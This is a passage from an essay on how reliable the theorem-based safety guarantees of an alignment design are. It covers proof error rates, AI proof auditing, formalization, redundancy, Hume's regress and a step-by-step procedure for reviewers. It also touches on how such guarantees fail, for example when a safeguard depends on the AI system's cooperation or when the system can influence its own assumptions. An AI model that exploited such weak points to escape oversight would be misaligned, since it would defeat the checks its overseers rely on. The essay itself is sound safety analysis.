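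Checking work with different tools seems to catch more errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a tool called OSVerify that found nontrivial mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. Three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong in a manuscript by another author, but OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof.

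False alarms are common in some tests. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel judged that 30% of the AI systems' mathematical objections to astrophysics papers were clearly false, as were 67% of those to machine-learning papers. But in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Castillo-Ramirez ran AI over a few dozen published papers in areas he knows, including one of his own. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. For a design with 20 theorems, false alarms would take some time to check, but the danger comes from missed errors.

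Suppose, then, that an audit catches 60% of false theorems and the team fixes them. Suppose also that full formalization makes the theory 99.9% reliable, the remainder being for bugs in the proof assistant. With the other three terms at the values used above, the products are:

| Design | Starting at 13.1% | Starting at 4.6% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-checked | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
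| Human-checked with an AI audit | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Fully formalized | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

If human-checked theorems are already 99% reliable, formalization adds only 0.05 to the confidence an audit achieves. If they are as unreliable as the papers Bergman reviewed, formalization triples that confidence. The main benefit of formalization is that the team's confidence no longer depends on the reliability of human checking, which nobody knows.

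Formalization also reduces what people have to read. In a human-checked theory, somebody must check that each of the 20 theorems states the result that the next proof uses. Lean checks those connections, so people can concentrate on the final statement and the definitions behind it, which they still have to read. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) argues that mathematicians who get a proof from an AI model have a responsibility to formalize it.

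Formalizing a theory used to take so much labour that there was good reason not to do it. In 2008 Hales estimated about a week of work per printed page. In *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, Bernstein (2025) reports spending a few weeks per paper on four of his own, and estimates a few months each for two others whose background was missing from the libraries. At three weeks each, 20 papers would take one person a little over a year. AI systems have since formalized far larger bodies of work in less than a month, so a team about to risk everything on a theory has little excuse for leaving it unformalized.

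### Whether the reference class is wrong

Any single error rate, such as one from ring theory papers or unrefereed preprints, may be a poor guide to an alignment theory that the world's best specialists have checked line by line. That checking should make the theory more reliable, but it also has few known examples and few outside users, which should make it more likely than average to be wrong. Nobody knows how these differences balance out.

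If a designer wants a 95% chance that all 20 theorems are true, no more than about one in 390 theorems of that kind can be false. For a 99% chance, the limit is about one in 2,000. Even the guess of one in 333 falls just short of the 95% target. To show with 95% confidence that a class of theorems meets the one-in-390 limit, someone would have to check about 1,170 of them and find none false. A designer who rejects the existing reference classes could propose a better one, but would need evidence of roughly that strength.

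### Whether important theorems survive anyway

Errors in serious mathematics can often be fixed without abandoning the results. Gwern's essay repeats Gian-Carlo Rota's story that David Hilbert's collected papers were full of mistakes. The publishers hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them, and over three years she repaired every paper without major changes to the theorems, except one that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis. Mathematicians now know that the standard axioms can neither prove nor disprove that hypothesis.

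Recent AI-written mathematics shows the same pattern. The main conclusions of the eleven preprints survived the mistakes that OSVerify found. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 14 proofs in OpenAI's October release that needed repairs, besides the three that OpenAI withdrew. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews 18 assessments of ten earlier OpenAI results and finds no unresolved confirmed error in a main result. However, the assessments varied in depth and had only partly checked some of the results' dependencies.

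However, a design that relies on 20 theorems needs all of them to be true. If a third of the proofs are flawed, as in Bergman's reviews, and nine out of ten theorems with flawed proofs are still true, then 3.3% of the theorems are false. The chance that all 20 are true is 51%.

A theorem may also have survived because somebody changed it slightly, and a one-attempt design may not have time for such repairs. Gwern suspects that mathematicians' intuition for which statements are true works only in the areas where they trained it, and quotes Anders Sandberg, who sees no such "nose for truth" in risk assessment. Sandberg thinks this may be because the field is interdisciplinary and messy. Alignment theory is at least as messy, so its researchers may lack that intuition too.

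### Whether redundancy protects the design

Designers can prepare a backup argument to rely on if another fails. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. The analysis was about whether the collider might make a black hole that swallows the Earth.

1. Several physical theories imply that any such black hole would evaporate at once.
2. If it did not evaporate, it would probably also be unable to shed its electric charge. Cosmic rays would have been making equally dangerous black holes for billions of years, and the Earth is still here.
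3. If it could do both, and could grow fast enough to matter, similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see.

Disaster happens only if all three arguments fail. If each has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if all three rest on a shared premise that has a 2% chance of being false, that chance is at least 2%, and adding a fourth argument from the same premise won't bring it below 2%.

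The same limit applies to an alignment design. If two unrelated sets of 20 theorems each have a 39% chance of being entirely true, and either set is enough to guarantee safety, the chance that at least one set holds is 63%. But if both sets use the same model of how the AI system behaves, and that model has only a 70% chance of being adequate, adding theorems cannot raise the chance that the guarantee holds above 70%. A safeguard that works for a different reason, such as physical limits on what the system can reach, would help more than another theorem about the same model.

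### Hume's regress

If every proof needs a check, it seems that every check needs one too. David Hume made this argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Whenever people judge something, they should allow for the chance that their judgement is faulty. But that allowance is another judgement, which may also be faulty, and so on. Hume argued that if each new doubt takes away a little confidence, there will eventually be none left. (He didn't think anyone could actually live like this.)

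The conclusion doesn't follow if the doubts shrink quickly enough. Suppose a theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the check on it has a 1% chance of being misleading, the check on that check has a 0.1% chance, and so on forever. Even if every doubt counts fully against the theory, 89% confidence remains.

Most doubts about a check shouldn't count fully against the design. If the check turns out to be worthless, the reviewer's confidence returns to its level before the check, which is rarely zero. Suppose a reviewer was 60% confident in a theory before a check and would be 90% confident after a reliable one. If the check has a 10% chance of being worthless, the reviewer should be 87% confident.

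Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and a report's risk estimate of one in a billion should be taken at face value, the remaining 10% chance that their own figure of one in a million is right still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million. They also answer the objection that their argument would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and *not* dropping it is just as likely to. A powerful AI system with the wrong goals is different, because researchers can describe how it might cause a disaster.

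In practice, a reviewer can stop adding checks once no plausible result of the next one would change the decision.

### How much confidence is enough

People set this limit very differently. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues show that a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require the chance of destroying the Earth to be below about 1.5 in ten million. A design with the product of 0.56 has a 44% chance of failure. If every failure killed everyone, that risk would be about three million times the collider limit, but it would still pass Yudkowsky's test, which requires a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

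The two standards differ partly because physicists could have left the collider switched off without losing much, while Yudkowsky expects somebody to build a dangerous AI system sooner or later. So the confidence a design needs depends on what will happen if nobody uses it, and checking the design's theorems cannot show that.

### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer could put all this together as follows.

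1. Write down exactly what would count as safe, and trace back from there to every theorem, definition and assumption the design needs. Cross out the rest.
2. Give each theorem a high and a low error rate from two different reference classes, and count each doubt once.
3. Measure how good the checks are by planting errors in copies of the proofs. If an audit finds 12 of 20 planted errors, its catch rate is probably between 36% and 81%.
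4. Ask someone who has not seen the formal statement to write down what the guarantee should say, and compare the two. Then try to prove the formal statement for a system that is obviously unsafe. If the proof succeeds, the statement is too weak.
5. List the assumptions with the evidence for each. Ord and colleagues suggest one team that tries to assess the risk objectively and another that tries to show the danger is real, with several rounds of mutual criticism.
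6. Test the finished system, especially the parts that no proof covers.
7. Estimate the chance that the design would still be safe if one of the terms failed, giving credit only to safeguards that don't depend on the same term.
8. Multiply the low values together, then the high ones. If both results lead to the same decision, stop. Otherwise, work on whichever term would change the result most for the effort.

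The reviewer should write the first set of numbers down before any results come in, and decide in advance what would change them.

| Term | Reasons to raise it | Reasons to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | A second team formalizes it independently; audits find nearly all the planted errors | Somebody finds a false lemma; a repair needs a new idea |
| Statement | An outsider's version matches; no proof works for an unsafe system | The proof is much easier than anyone expected |
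| Assumptions | They hold in tests designed to break them | One fails in a weaker system; the AI system can influence whether they hold |
| Implementation | Outside testers find nothing in the unverified parts | Engineers change the system after the review |
| Safe despite a failure | A separate safeguard works when testers disable the main one | The safeguard needs the AI system's cooperation |

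A single result can change these numbers a lot. Suppose a reviewer thinks a theory is equally likely to be careful work, with 1% of its theorems false, or careless work, with 13.1% false. The chance that all 20 theorems are true is then 44%. The team picks five at random and formalizes them. If all five are true, the theory is more likely to be careful work, and the chance that the other 15 are true rises to 61%. If exactly one is false, the team can repair it, but the theory is now more likely to be careless work, and the chance that the other 15 are true is only 21%. The team should then formalize those 15 before going any further, because repairing one theorem doesn't fix errors in the others.
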